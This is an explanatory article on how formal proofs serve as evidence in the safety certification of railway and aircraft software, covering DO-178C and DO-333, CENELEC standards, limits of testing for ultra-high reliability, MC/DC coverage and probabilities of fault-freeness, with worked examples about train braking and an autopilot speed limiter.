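# Formal proof as evidence in the safety certification of railway and aircraft software

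## What is safety certification, and what is a formal proof?

Safety certification is the process in which a company convinces an authority, or an assessor independent of the project, that a product is safe enough to enter service. Aircraft and railway signalling now depend on software, so the company must also provide evidence about the software. Most of that evidence has traditionally come from tests, in which engineers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the requirements. A formal proof is another kind of evidence, a mathematical demonstration that a program, or a model of the program, has a stated property for every input the model allows. It can therefore cover inputs that nobody thought to test, but it establishes only the stated property, and only under the assumptions made in the proof.

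### Who certifies what

In aviation, a company seeking approval, called the applicant, applies to an authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The authority approves an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment together with its software, and does not certify the software by itself. For the software, applicants follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* both recognise DO-178C and describe its guidance as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and evidence that the applicant has satisfied them. EASA does not make DO-178C compulsory, but few applicants have reason to propose another route, which EASA would have to approve. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*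 (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) described compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, as "the primary means of securing regulatory approval".

Railways divide the work among more parties. The supplier develops the software under a standard from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation. From 2001 the standard for signalling software was EN 50128. Its successor, EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), also covers software on board trains. National standards bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw EN 50128, but it will stay in project files for years because software developed under any version of it may still count as compliant.

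For all but the least critical software, the supplier or the customer must appoint an assessor, who judges whether the software meets its requirements and is fit for its purpose. CENELEC requires the assessor to be organisationally independent of the project team, but the assessor can still work for the supplier. The assessor may read every project document, watch the tests and ask for more verification.

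The supplier must also write a safety case for the signalling system as a whole. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. CENELEC's *EN 50129:2018* defines the term more narrowly, as a documented demonstration that the product complies with its specified safety requirements. (A new edition, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), appeared in May 2026 and will replace the 2018 one by May 2029.) An independent safety assessor examines the safety case, and a safety authority authorises the system's operation.

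European Union law also requires anyone proposing a significant change to the railway to appoint an independent assessment body, which examines how the proposer has managed the risks (EU Agency for Railways, *AsBo Recommendation For Use Nr 02*, 2023). The consultancy Risktec, in *CSM-RA and EN 50126*, considers the safety assessor's task harder, because the assessor must give a professional view on fitness for use, while the assessment body checks the proposer's use of the risk process and evaluates the results. One organisation almost always does both jobs, according to *Safety Management*, a guide by the consultancy Ricardo.

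### Software levels and safety integrity levels

Faults in an aircraft's flight controls deserve more scrutiny than faults in its cabin entertainment system. Engineers therefore begin with a system safety assessment, which determines how a software failure would affect the aircraft and sets the software level accordingly. At level A, a failure could be catastrophic; levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor failure conditions; at level E, a failure has no effect on safety. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, the level determines how rigorously the applicant must develop and test the software. Higher levels have more objectives, and more of them require checking by someone who did not do the work.

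The railway grades are safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Below SIL 1 is a grade called Basic Integrity, which requires no assessor. CENELEC lists techniques for each grade in a table and ranks them as mandatory, highly recommended, recommended or not recommended. The required techniques are the same for SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the same for SIL 3 and SIL 4. A supplier may omit a highly recommended technique but must record why its alternative is adequate, unless it uses a combination of techniques that the standard already approves.

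In both gradings, a level specifies how closely the software must be examined. It does not measure the software's quality. Engineers choose the level by considering the whole system, before anyone has written the code. Whether tests alone can support the failure rates associated with the top levels is a separate and difficult question.

### From a system requirement to machine code

Suppose a railway wants a train protection system, the equipment that applies the brakes when a driver fails to. One system requirement is that the train must stop before the end of the track it has permission to use. Software engineers turn this into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do as seen from outside. For example, it must command the emergency brake when the distance left is no longer than the braking distance at the present speed. Designers then produce an architecture and low-level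 requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so one low-level requirement might be that a function returns the speed squared. The programmer writes source code for it, and a compiler translates the source code into executable object code, which is the only item in the chain that runs on the train.

"High-level" and "low-level" are the aviation terms. Railway engineers speak of a software requirements specification, an architecture and a component design, but they progress from general to detailed in much the same way.

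Verification means checking that the software meets its requirements. Engineers check at each stage of development that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, and so on. Under DO-178B, as Brown and colleagues describe it, they do this by reviewing and analysing the requirements, architecture and source code, and by testing the object code. Validation means checking that the requirements themselves are right. For example, if the required braking formula ignores downhill gradients, a train can overrun even though the code meets its requirements.

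Formal proof is mostly a tool for verification. It can expose a contradiction between two requirements, but it can do little to show whether a requirement should exist. Designers often add derived requirements, which do not trace to any higher-level requirement. Brown and colleagues leave it to human reviewers to decide whether each one is justified.

Railway projects also assign the two activities to different people. CENELEC bars verifiers and validators from writing the requirements, the design or the code. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the validator may not report to the project manager. At every level, the software goes into operation only after the validator has authorised it.

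### Formal methods and soundness

A formal method combines a model whose meaning is defined mathematically with an analysis that establishes properties of the model. The model may be a set of requirements in mathematical notation (a formal specification), a diagram of states and transitions with exact rules, or the source code itself, if the programming language is defined precisely enough. Even careful English does not qualify, because no analysis can establish what follows from it.

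The analysis must also be sound, which means that it never reports something as true when it may be false. A sound analysis can still be useless, since one that returned "cannot tell" for every question would be sound. Soundness is also relative to the model of the program. If the model treats numbers as unlimited in size but the computer stores them in 16 bits, a sound analysis of the model can "prove" that a sum never overflows. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out the conditions under which an applicant may use formal analysis as evidence.

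Wiels (2014), in *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards*, pointed out that certifiers verify a set of objectives about embedded software's requirements, architecture, source code and object code. They do this because nobody can verify directly that the software is correct. People have found bugs in certified software, so certification does not guarantee correctness. Wiels could not tell whether the fault lay in the objectives or in how applicants had met them.

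CENELEC is equally cautious. The introduction to EN 50716 says there is still no known way to prove that safety-related software of any real complexity is free of faults, especially faults in its specification and design. This is better read as a limit on what a proof can be about than as a dismissal of formal proof. An engineer can write down and prove the property that a result never exceeds 32,767, but proving that there are no faults would require a complete and correct account of what everyone wanted.

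### Deductive proof, with an example

The three families of formal methods are deductive proof, model checking and abstract interpretation. Deductive proof shows that a property follows by logical steps. To apply it to code, engineers start with the source code and a formal specification, typically a precondition (what must be true when a function starts) and a postcondition (what will be true when it finishes). From the code and specification, a tool generates proof obligations, which are logical statements that must all be proved to show that the code is correct. An automatic prover, a person, or both then try to prove, or "discharge", these obligations.

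The function that squares the train's speed takes a whole number of kilometres per hour, *v*, which is never negative. It stores *v* × *v* in a signed 16-bit integer, whose maximum is 32,767. The testers try 0, 1, 90, 160 and 180 km/h. Every test passes, since even the largest result, 32,400, fits. The first test alone achieves complete structural coverage, the measure of how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, because the function has one line and no branches.

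The input could in principle be any number the format can hold, so the obligation for "no overflow" reads:

*for every v from 0 to 32,767, v × v ≤ 32,767.*

No sound prover can prove this, because it is false. The square of 182 is 33,124, which is more than 32,767, the largest value a signed 16-bit integer can hold. On a typical processor the stored value would wrap round to 33,124 − 65,536 = −32,412, and a program that used this negative number to find the braking distance may well calculate that the train has more than enough room to stop.

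The engineer therefore adds a precondition: speed is at most 181. The obligation becomes:

*for every v from 0 to 181, v × v ≤ 32,767.*

The square of *v* increases with *v*, so only the largest value, 181, needs to be checked. Its square is 32,761, six below the limit, and the prover completes the proof immediately.

The danger now lies in the code that calls the function, because every caller must provably pass on a speed of at most 181. The engineer can trace this requirement back through the program, caller by caller, to the point where the speed arrives from a sensor. The proof can go no further, so the precondition becomes an assumption that someone must justify by other means. A speed limit of 160 on the line is not enough to justify it, since the protection system exists because some trains exceed the limit. A sensor that reads 5 per cent high would also report a true speed of 175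 as 184.

A better solution is to add an input check that orders braking whenever the reading is above 181 and never passes that reading on. The engineer can prove that the check does this. Another is to compute and store the square in 32 bits, which can hold even the largest possible result, 1,073,676,289, so the precondition becomes unnecessary. With either solution, Brown and colleagues' rule is that every remaining assumption must be verified.

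When deductive proof fails, it usually leaves an obligation unproved. The code may be wrong, the specification may lack a precondition, or the prover may be unable to find a proof of a true statement. Working out which takes skill, whereas a computer can usually check a finished proof easily. Engineers can also use refinement, in which they prove the steps from specification to code, as railway suppliers do with the B method.

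### Model checking and abstract interpretation

A model checker takes a model of a system and a property, and explores every state the model can reach. If the property fails, the tool returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that leads to the failure. For a model of a train that accelerates by 1 km/h at a time, the counterexample would be the run from 0 to 182 km/h, where the property fails. Engineers value counterexamples highly because they show what went wrong, which an open proof obligation often does not.

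Model checking can fail by running out of memory or time. One 16-bit variable has 65,536 possible values, two have about 4.3 billion combinations, and three have about 281 trillion. Tools can avoid visiting these states one by one, but *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) still describes model checking as push-button analysis within state-space limits. It contrasts this with theorem proving, which can handle infinite-state systems but needs more guidance from the user. Model checking can also fail because the engineer's model may leave out behaviour that matters, which the tool cannot report.

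Abstract interpretation works on the program itself and usually needs no specification from the engineer beyond a few facts about the inputs. The tool is built to check a particular kind of property, such as overflow, stack size or running time. It computes a safe over-estimate of everything the program can do rather than following exact values, for instance by tracking only the lowest and highest value each variable could take. If speed lies between 0 and 181, its square lies between 0 and 32,761, and the tool reports that no overflow is possible. Without the upper bound on speed, it raises an alarm.

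Its typical failure is the false alarm. Suppose the next line of the program computes *v* × *v* − *v* and then takes the square root. For whole numbers from 0 upward, that difference is never negative. A tool that tracks only ranges does not record that both terms come from the same *v*, so it subtracts the largest *v* from the smallest square, gets −181, and warns of the square root of a negative number. The warning is wrong, but the analysis is still sound because it reported an error that cannot happen rather than missing one that can. An engineer must now examine the alarm by hand or use a more precise analysis, which takes more computing time. Wiels describes this as a compromise between precision and tractability in which soundness is the one characteristic that cannot be given up.

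### Proof engineering

When software changes, its proofs have to change too. If a new sensor reports speed in tenths of a kilometre per hour, the bound of 181 now means 18.1 km/h, and proofs fail throughout the program in functions that nobody has touched. Proof engineering is the work of writing, organising, repairing and re-running proofs over the life of a product. *QED at Large*, a survey by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), defines it as software engineering for proofs. It reports that in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, specifications and proofs made up 87 per cent of the roughly 35,000 lines in the original development, and the compiler itself made up the rest. The first correctness proofs for an operating system kernel took about 20 person-years, and by 2014 the kernel's specifications and proof scripts ran to 480,000 lines. At that size, Ringer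 and colleagues report, a seemingly unrelated change can break a proof, so proof engineers re-check proofs after each change, much as programmers re-run their tests.

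## How much confidence can tests give, and how much can proof add?

Testers cannot try every input to a program that controls a train or an aircraft. Suppose a braking function takes four 16-bit inputs: speed, distance left, gradient and brake pressure. These have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and testing them all at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years. That assumes the output depends only on the present inputs. If the program also stores earlier readings, for example to smooth a noisy speed signal, testers would have to try sequences of inputs, of which there are vastly more. They would also need a way to determine the correct output for every test.

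Testers therefore take a sample of inputs. They can choose inputs in the proportions that occur in service, which lets them estimate how often the program will fail, or they can derive inputs from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Aviation relies on the second method, largely because no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the failure rates it requires.

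### How long a test would have to run

Aviation authorities use a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour as a guide for failures that could be catastrophic. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains the figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures. For none of them to happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur only about once in a billion hours.

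To see how much testing would support such a rate, let the program receive *K* inputs an hour and fail on each with the same small probability *r*. Its chance of running for *t* hours without failure is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *K* × *t* times. This is very close to exp(−λ*t*), where λ = *K* × *r* is the failure rate per hour. Now suppose the testers see no failures. If the true rate were 10⁻⁹ or higher, the chance of such a clean run would be at most exp(−10⁻⁹ × *t*). For 99 per cent confidence that chance must be no more than 1 per cent, so

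*t* ≥ ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 billion hours,

or some 525,000 years. A thousand computers running side by side would still need 525 years. If one of them failed once, the same confidence would take about 6.6 billion hours.

Two papers from 1993 set out this limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With ten thousand copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

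Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to the same conclusion through Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. To justify even odds on a billion hours, the observer must either see the program run for a billion hours without failure or start with good grounds for a strong belief in it.

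Fixing the faults that testing reveals does not overcome the limits of testing, because reliability improves more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair may also introduce a new fault.

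All these figures assume that the failure rate is constant, that each input is an independent trial, and that the testers recognise every failure. Above all, they assume that the tests resemble operation. If a test campaign for train protection seldom simulates wheels slipping on wet leaves, a million hours without failure provide little evidence of how the system will perform in autumn.

Testing is more practical for systems that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor. Supporting a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, which testers can simulate much faster than they would arise in operation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider such testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴.

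Testing cannot practically demonstrate the reliability required of SIL 4 functions that run continuously. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 requires them to fail less than once in 10⁸ hours, and supporting that claim would take 460 million hours without a failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, although another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

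### Structural coverage

The drafters of the avionics standard considered numerical limits on the errors left in software after verification. They concluded that no available method gave results they could trust enough, as Littlewood and Strigini recount. Applicants instead derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

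A decision is a true-or-false expression such as "A and (B or C)", and A, B and C are its conditions. To meet the DO-178C definition of modified condition/decision coverage, tests must make every condition and every decision both true and false, and show that each condition independently affects the decision's outcome (*Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust*, 2024).

Suppose a train must brake if it is moving (A) and either it is too close to the end of its permitted track (B) or it has lost contact with the trackside equipment (C). Two tests are enough for decision coverage, and C could be false in both. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

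| Test | A: moving | B: too close | C: contact lost | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C, and the outcome changes within each pair. Trying every combination would take eight tests, so the reduction here is small, but it grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, and MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) describes a looser form called masking, in which other conditions may change between two tests if they cannot influence the outcome. Masking lowers the minimum for ten conditions to seven tests.

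A program can pass all four tests, achieve full MC/DC and still be wrong. If the programmer wrote "A and exactly one of B and C", the program would give the required results on these tests, and each condition would still affect the outcome. But the train would not brake if it was moving, too close to the end of its track and out of contact at the same time.

Coverage is even less help with code that is missing. If the programmer forgot about C and wrote "A and B", tests 1 to 3 would pass and would achieve full MC/DC of the code as written. The fault would be found only if somebody read the requirement and wrote test 4. A prover could not prove either version correct, because neither agrees with the requirement for all eight combinations. But if the requirement itself omitted C, the proof would succeed and the tests would pass.

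Coverage is more useful as a check on the tests and the requirements. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby points out that a gap in coverage may therefore show that the testing was not thorough, that the requirements are less detailed than the code, or that the code contains something that can never run. An applicant who wants to replace tests with proof must find another way to detect all three problems. Applicants have a commercial reason to try, since Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers thought MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

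### The probability that software is fault-free

Safety targets for a system are failure rates, and a proof does not produce a failure rate. It gives reason to believe that certain faults are absent. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, connect the two through the probability that the software is fault-free, which they define as having no fault that could violate a safety requirement in the intended use. Call this probability *p*. If the software does have such faults, let it fail on each demand with probability *q*. Fault-free software survives any number of demands, so

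P(no failure in *n* demands) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With *q* at 10⁻⁴, about the best that testing can support, the formula gives:

| Demands (*n*) | No failure if *p* = 0 | No failure if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 93.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 90.0% |

The probability that the system has never failed cannot drop below *p*, however long it stays in service. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 per cent sure that it will handle them all without failing, engineers could show that *q* is no higher than 10⁻⁵, which would take about 460,000 failure-free tests at 99 per cent confidence. Alternatively, they could justify a 90 per cent probability that the software is fault-free.

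For a single demand, the probability of failure is (1 − *p*) × *q*, where *p* is the probability that the software has no faults and *q* is the probability that it fails if it has any. Rushby uses this product to compare nuclear regulation with aircraft certification. Nuclear regulators assume that the software has faults (*p* = 0) and typically want tests to show that *q* is below 10⁻³. If they accepted a *p* of 0.9, tests would need to show only that *q* is below 10⁻², which could reduce the number of failure-free demands needed from 4,600 to 460. Aircraft certification in effect assumes that faulty software is certain to fail (*q* = 1), so its case depends entirely on *p*.

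Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that the public would accept a claim based on *p* alone. A 90 per cent probability that avionics software has no catastrophic fault might satisfy the rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the life of the fleet. But if the remaining 10 per cent could mean a failure on one flight in a hundred, most people would want evidence about *q* as well. Fairly modest evidence could be enough, and tests can provide it.

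A proof can raise *p* but cannot make it 1, because the formal specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish a valid proof of correctness from "perfection", by which they mean having no faults when judged against what the requirements should have been.

### Two channels, one of them simple

Many safety systems have two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. If each channel fails on one demand in a thousand and the failures are independent, both will fail together on one demand in a million. Independence can't be assumed for two ordinary programs, because some demands are harder to handle than others. When one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions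 failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Littlewood and Rushby consider a different pair. Channel A is a complex program that fails on a random demand with probability *a*. Channel B is simple enough that it may be fault-free, and *b* is the probability that it has a fault. They based the pair on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has a primary system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup.

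The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that a faulty B fails whenever A does. But whether B has a fault is a permanent fact about B, and it carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. It is therefore legitimate to multiply the two probabilities:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *a* × *b*.

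Tests can supply *a*. Proof is well suited to supporting a low *b*, because small programs with few requirements are the easiest to specify and prove.

This bound treats *a* and *b* as known numbers, whereas an assessor has only beliefs about them, and one discovery can change both beliefs. If A fails during testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability *C* for causes that the channels share, and assume that the system then always fails. The bound becomes

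*C* + (1 − *C*) × *a* × *b*.

With *C* = 10⁻⁵, *a* = 10⁻³ and *b* = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels soon stops helping because *C* stays the same. If *a* and *b* are both 10⁻⁴, their product is only 10⁻⁸, but the total is still just above 10⁻⁵.

Shared causes of failure are a practical concern. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A separate computer was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby class this as essentially a common-cause failure. A second channel can also do harm by acting when it should not, for example by triggering needless emergency braking, so engineers must weigh this risk against the added protection.

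### Where the value of *p* comes from

The weakest point in all these arguments is the value of *p*. Engineers cannot count fault-free programs the way they count test failures, because even decades of operation without a failure do not prove that a program has no faults.

One possible source of confidence is the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 0.92. It takes 98 to reach 0.99 and 9,998 to reach 0.9999, the top of the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible for a highly assured channel. No railway supplier or avionics company has a record that long. The earlier products must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two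 pieces of software are.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a developer could instead estimate how many faults the software had before verification and what share of them the verification catches. If a small program probably had two faults and the proofs and other checks catch 95 per cent, the developer should expect 0.1 faults to remain, which makes *p* at least 0.9. But both estimates have to come from past projects, and nobody knows exactly how many faults those contained.

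Expert judgement is not much more reliable. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and may never find out whether one was fault-free. Littlewood and Rushby admit that there is no experience in assessing these probabilities, and say they therefore chose a cautious value of *b*. Rushby's estimates for level A software show how wide the uncertainty is. Taken at face value, the safety record could imply a probability of faults of around 10⁻⁹, but he thinks 10⁻⁴ is plausible after allowing for known incidents and whole-aircraft testing.

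Conservative Bayesian inference deals with part of the problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the assessor states *p* and leaves *q* open. Suppose *p* is 0.9, the software has handled 4,600 demands without failure, and the question is whether it will handle another 4,600. If *q* were 10⁻³, the tests would almost certainly have exposed a faulty program, so the chance of success is 99.9 per cent. If *q* were 10⁻⁶, even a faulty program would probably run without failure, and the chance is 99.95 per cent. The worst case is a *q* of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which gives 97.4 per cent, so the assessor can claim at least that chance of success without knowing *q*.

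Even a *p* of 0.5 gives 83 per cent in the same calculation. A moderately convincing proof can therefore be valuable when the software also has a long record of failure-free operation. The benefit shrinks when the prediction covers a much longer period than that record, and over a very long future the guarantee falls to *p* itself.

This caution can greatly increase the amount of testing needed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many failure-free demands would justify 99 per cent confidence that software will handle the next 46 without failure. An assessor who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602. An assessor who keeps only a few features of that starting belief, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs between about 39,000 and 47,000. Salako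 and Muhammad also warn that the worst case depends on what is being predicted, so an assumption that is cautious for one prediction may be optimistic for another. Their calculation, like the simpler ones, treats demands as independent, and they cite work showing that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

Even with worst-case reasoning about *q*, the assessor must still supply *p*. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) look for support in the long, failure-free operation of earlier, similar systems built by the same process. This suits railway suppliers better than most, since they may install one family of products on many lines, but the assessor has to judge whether the systems are similar enough. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software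 Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the underlying theory that following a standard gives confidence in fault-freeness, and that this confidence supports predictions of failure-free operation.

Until there is better data, it seems wiser to try a range of values for *p* than to report one as a measurement. If a system would be acceptable even with *p* at 0.5, the assessor need not settle how much confidence the proof adds. If the system is acceptable only with *p* at 0.9999, the safety case depends on a number nobody can yet justify, and a simpler design or an independent second channel would help more than further argument about the proof.

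If a software fault causes even one failure in service, the claim is overturned and *p* drops to zero. An assessor who has made no other assumption about *q* must then allow that *q* could be very high. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength because it matches how engineers withdraw a supposedly fault-free product when it fails, then find and correct the fault. The corrected program is a new product, and its value of *p* needs a new justification.

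## When does the avionics standard accept a proof instead of a test?

Since December 2011, a company developing aircraft software under DO-178C has been able to submit a proof instead of a test for many of the standard's verification objectives. The conditions are in DO-333, the formal methods supplement. The company must justify the proof method, its assumptions and the translation of each requirement into mathematics. It must also find other ways to detect the problems that structural coverage would have exposed, and show that what holds for the source code holds for the program that runs on the aircraft. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory.

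### From alternative method to supplement

DO-178B, published in 1992, mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. Many of its objectives referred explicitly to testing, and it included no other way to verify the executable object code. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) explained that the applicant alone had to convince the authority. Airbus won credit for formal methods on the A380, but Joyce, who belonged to the group that drafted the supplement, understood that this had not been easy.

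Users of DO-178B complained to RTCA and EUROCAE about the difficulty. One wrote that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. This user wanted the standard to explain how to deal with formal methods when a project used them, but not to recommend them.

The committee revising the standard first met in March 2005. Its formal methods subgroup included engineers from Airbus, Dassault Aviation and Rockwell Collins, as well as staff from the FAA and EASA. Companies wanted the new edition to accept formal methods, but nobody saw a need to make compliance harder. According to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the revisers aimed to improve the standard "without raising the bar".

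The new guidance is in a supplement, DO-333, which changes the core standard only where necessary. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* describes DO-333 and its related supplements as adding, modifying or deleting content in the core standard. Joyce notes that the formal methods supplement follows the core almost paragraph by paragraph and keeps its vocabulary, even where a formal methods specialist would find it odd.

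According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), DO-333 allows an applicant to use formal methods for part of a few objectives or as the main evidence for many. A company that writes its requirements in a formal notation but verifies them with ordinary reviews and tests does not need DO-333.

### What the FAA and EASA recognise

The FAA's *AC 20-115C* (2013) recognised DO-333, and EASA's *Amendment 10 to AMC-20* (2013) updated the European guidance to DO-178C two months later. The current editions are AC 20-115D, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and its European counterpart, AMC 20-115D, also from 2017. Both recognise DO-333 and its European equivalent, ED-216, by name, and the two agencies harmonised the technical content as far as they could.

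An applicant who chooses the FAA's route must follow it in all applicable respects. DO-333 makes sense only together with DO-178C, so the applicant cannot use it alone. The certification plan should therefore explain how the applicant will use the two documents together, which objectives from each apply to which software components, and how the planned activities will meet those objectives. A company that intends to prove one component and test the rest has to say so in the plan.

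Companies with established DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software under certain conditions. If those processes include formal methods, EASA and the FAA each require having evaluated and accepted them on an earlier certified project. A company that keeps its DO-178B processes is not allowed to declare that the new software satisfies DO-178C. This option mainly helps companies that negotiated their own arrangements before the supplement existed.

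The FAA plans to replace its circular with AC 20-115E, which the FAA (2025) called a potential revision. In a June 2026 status report, the FAA (2026) linked it to DO-395, a supplement on commercial and open-source software that the committee was then still writing. The other revisions under way also concern subjects other than formal methods. RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2026) records requests to change the documents on tool qualification and model-based development and the volume of supporting information. EUROCAE's *WG-117*, the page of the European working group on aviation software, gives target dates of 2029 and 2030 for these and lists no new edition of the formal methods supplement, so applicants will probably use the 2011 text for years.

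### What the applicant must show about the method

For example, an autopilot may contain a small function that limits speed. It receives a demanded speed and a maximum speed, both as signed 16-bit integers in knots, and returns the speed that the aircraft should fly. Its requirement is "The commanded speed shall not exceed the maximum." Before the authority gives credit for a proof that the function meets this requirement, the applicant must establish four things.

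The notation must be formal, with a precise, unambiguous and mathematically defined syntax and meaning. Ordinary programming languages can make this requirement hard to meet. The C standard, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the arguments of a function call, so two compilers can turn the same code into programs that behave differently. An applicant who proves properties of C code must therefore keep to a subset whose meaning is unambiguous, or use an analysis that covers every permitted order.

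The applicant must justify that the analysis is sound for each method. Joyce notes that soundness can fail in the underlying logic, the software tool, any axioms that engineers add, or assumptions about the subject matter. Added axioms are a particular risk because they can contradict each other. If one engineer states that the maximum is always positive and another states that it is zero when the autopilot is off, a prover can derive anything from the contradiction, including that the limiter is correct.

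In 2011 Joyce could not say what an applicant should give an authority as objective evidence that a formal method is sound. He attributed such open questions to the drafters' wish to accommodate every established formal method and, they hoped, future ones. An applicant must also assess whether each tool needs to be qualified under DO-330. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified this way.

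Every assumption must be described and justified. The limiter's proof might assume that the maximum is never negative, that the demanded speed comes from a single source, and that the target computer stores integers in the format the proof uses.

Finally, the formal statement must be a conservative representation of the written requirement, so that anything proved of the formal version is also true of the original. Suppose an engineer formalises the limiter's requirement as "output < maximum". This is conservative because it is stricter than the written requirement, but it is inconvenient because a correct limiter that returns exactly the maximum would fail it. Writing "output ≤ maximum + 5" to allow for rounding would be unacceptable, because a limiter that returns 253 knots against a maximum of 250 would pass the proof and violate the written requirement.

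The same condition applies when engineers simplify a model. Joyce gives the example of a system in which inputs *x* and *y* can each switch electrical power on, and *z* switches it off. If an engineer deletes *y* to keep the model small, the model implies that once *z* has switched the power off, it stays off until the next *x*. That is false of the real system and dangerous to rely on. A conservative model would omit *y* but allow the power to come on at any time after *z*, without representing the cause. It could still support a proof that the power stays on from *x* until the next *z*, which is true.

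A proof tool cannot check whether the mathematics matches the meaning of an English sentence, so somebody has to review or analyse the translation. Brown and colleagues warn that this may be difficult if the gap between the two versions is large. Joyce adds that engineers often use deliberately non-conservative models because such models are good at finding faults. These models can be valuable during development, but a result showing no faults cannot replace a test.

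### Four activities in place of structural coverage

A proof does not run the program, so structural coverage, the share of statements or decisions exercised, cannot show whether the proof work was sufficient. DO-333 replaces it with four activities. The applicant must still show that every requirement has a verification case, which may be a proof instead of a test.

Proof does best on the first criterion, complete coverage of each requirement, but the assumptions need careful checking. If the proof assumes the maximum speed is between 0 and 400 knots, but another part of the program can send −1, the proof does not completely cover the requirement.

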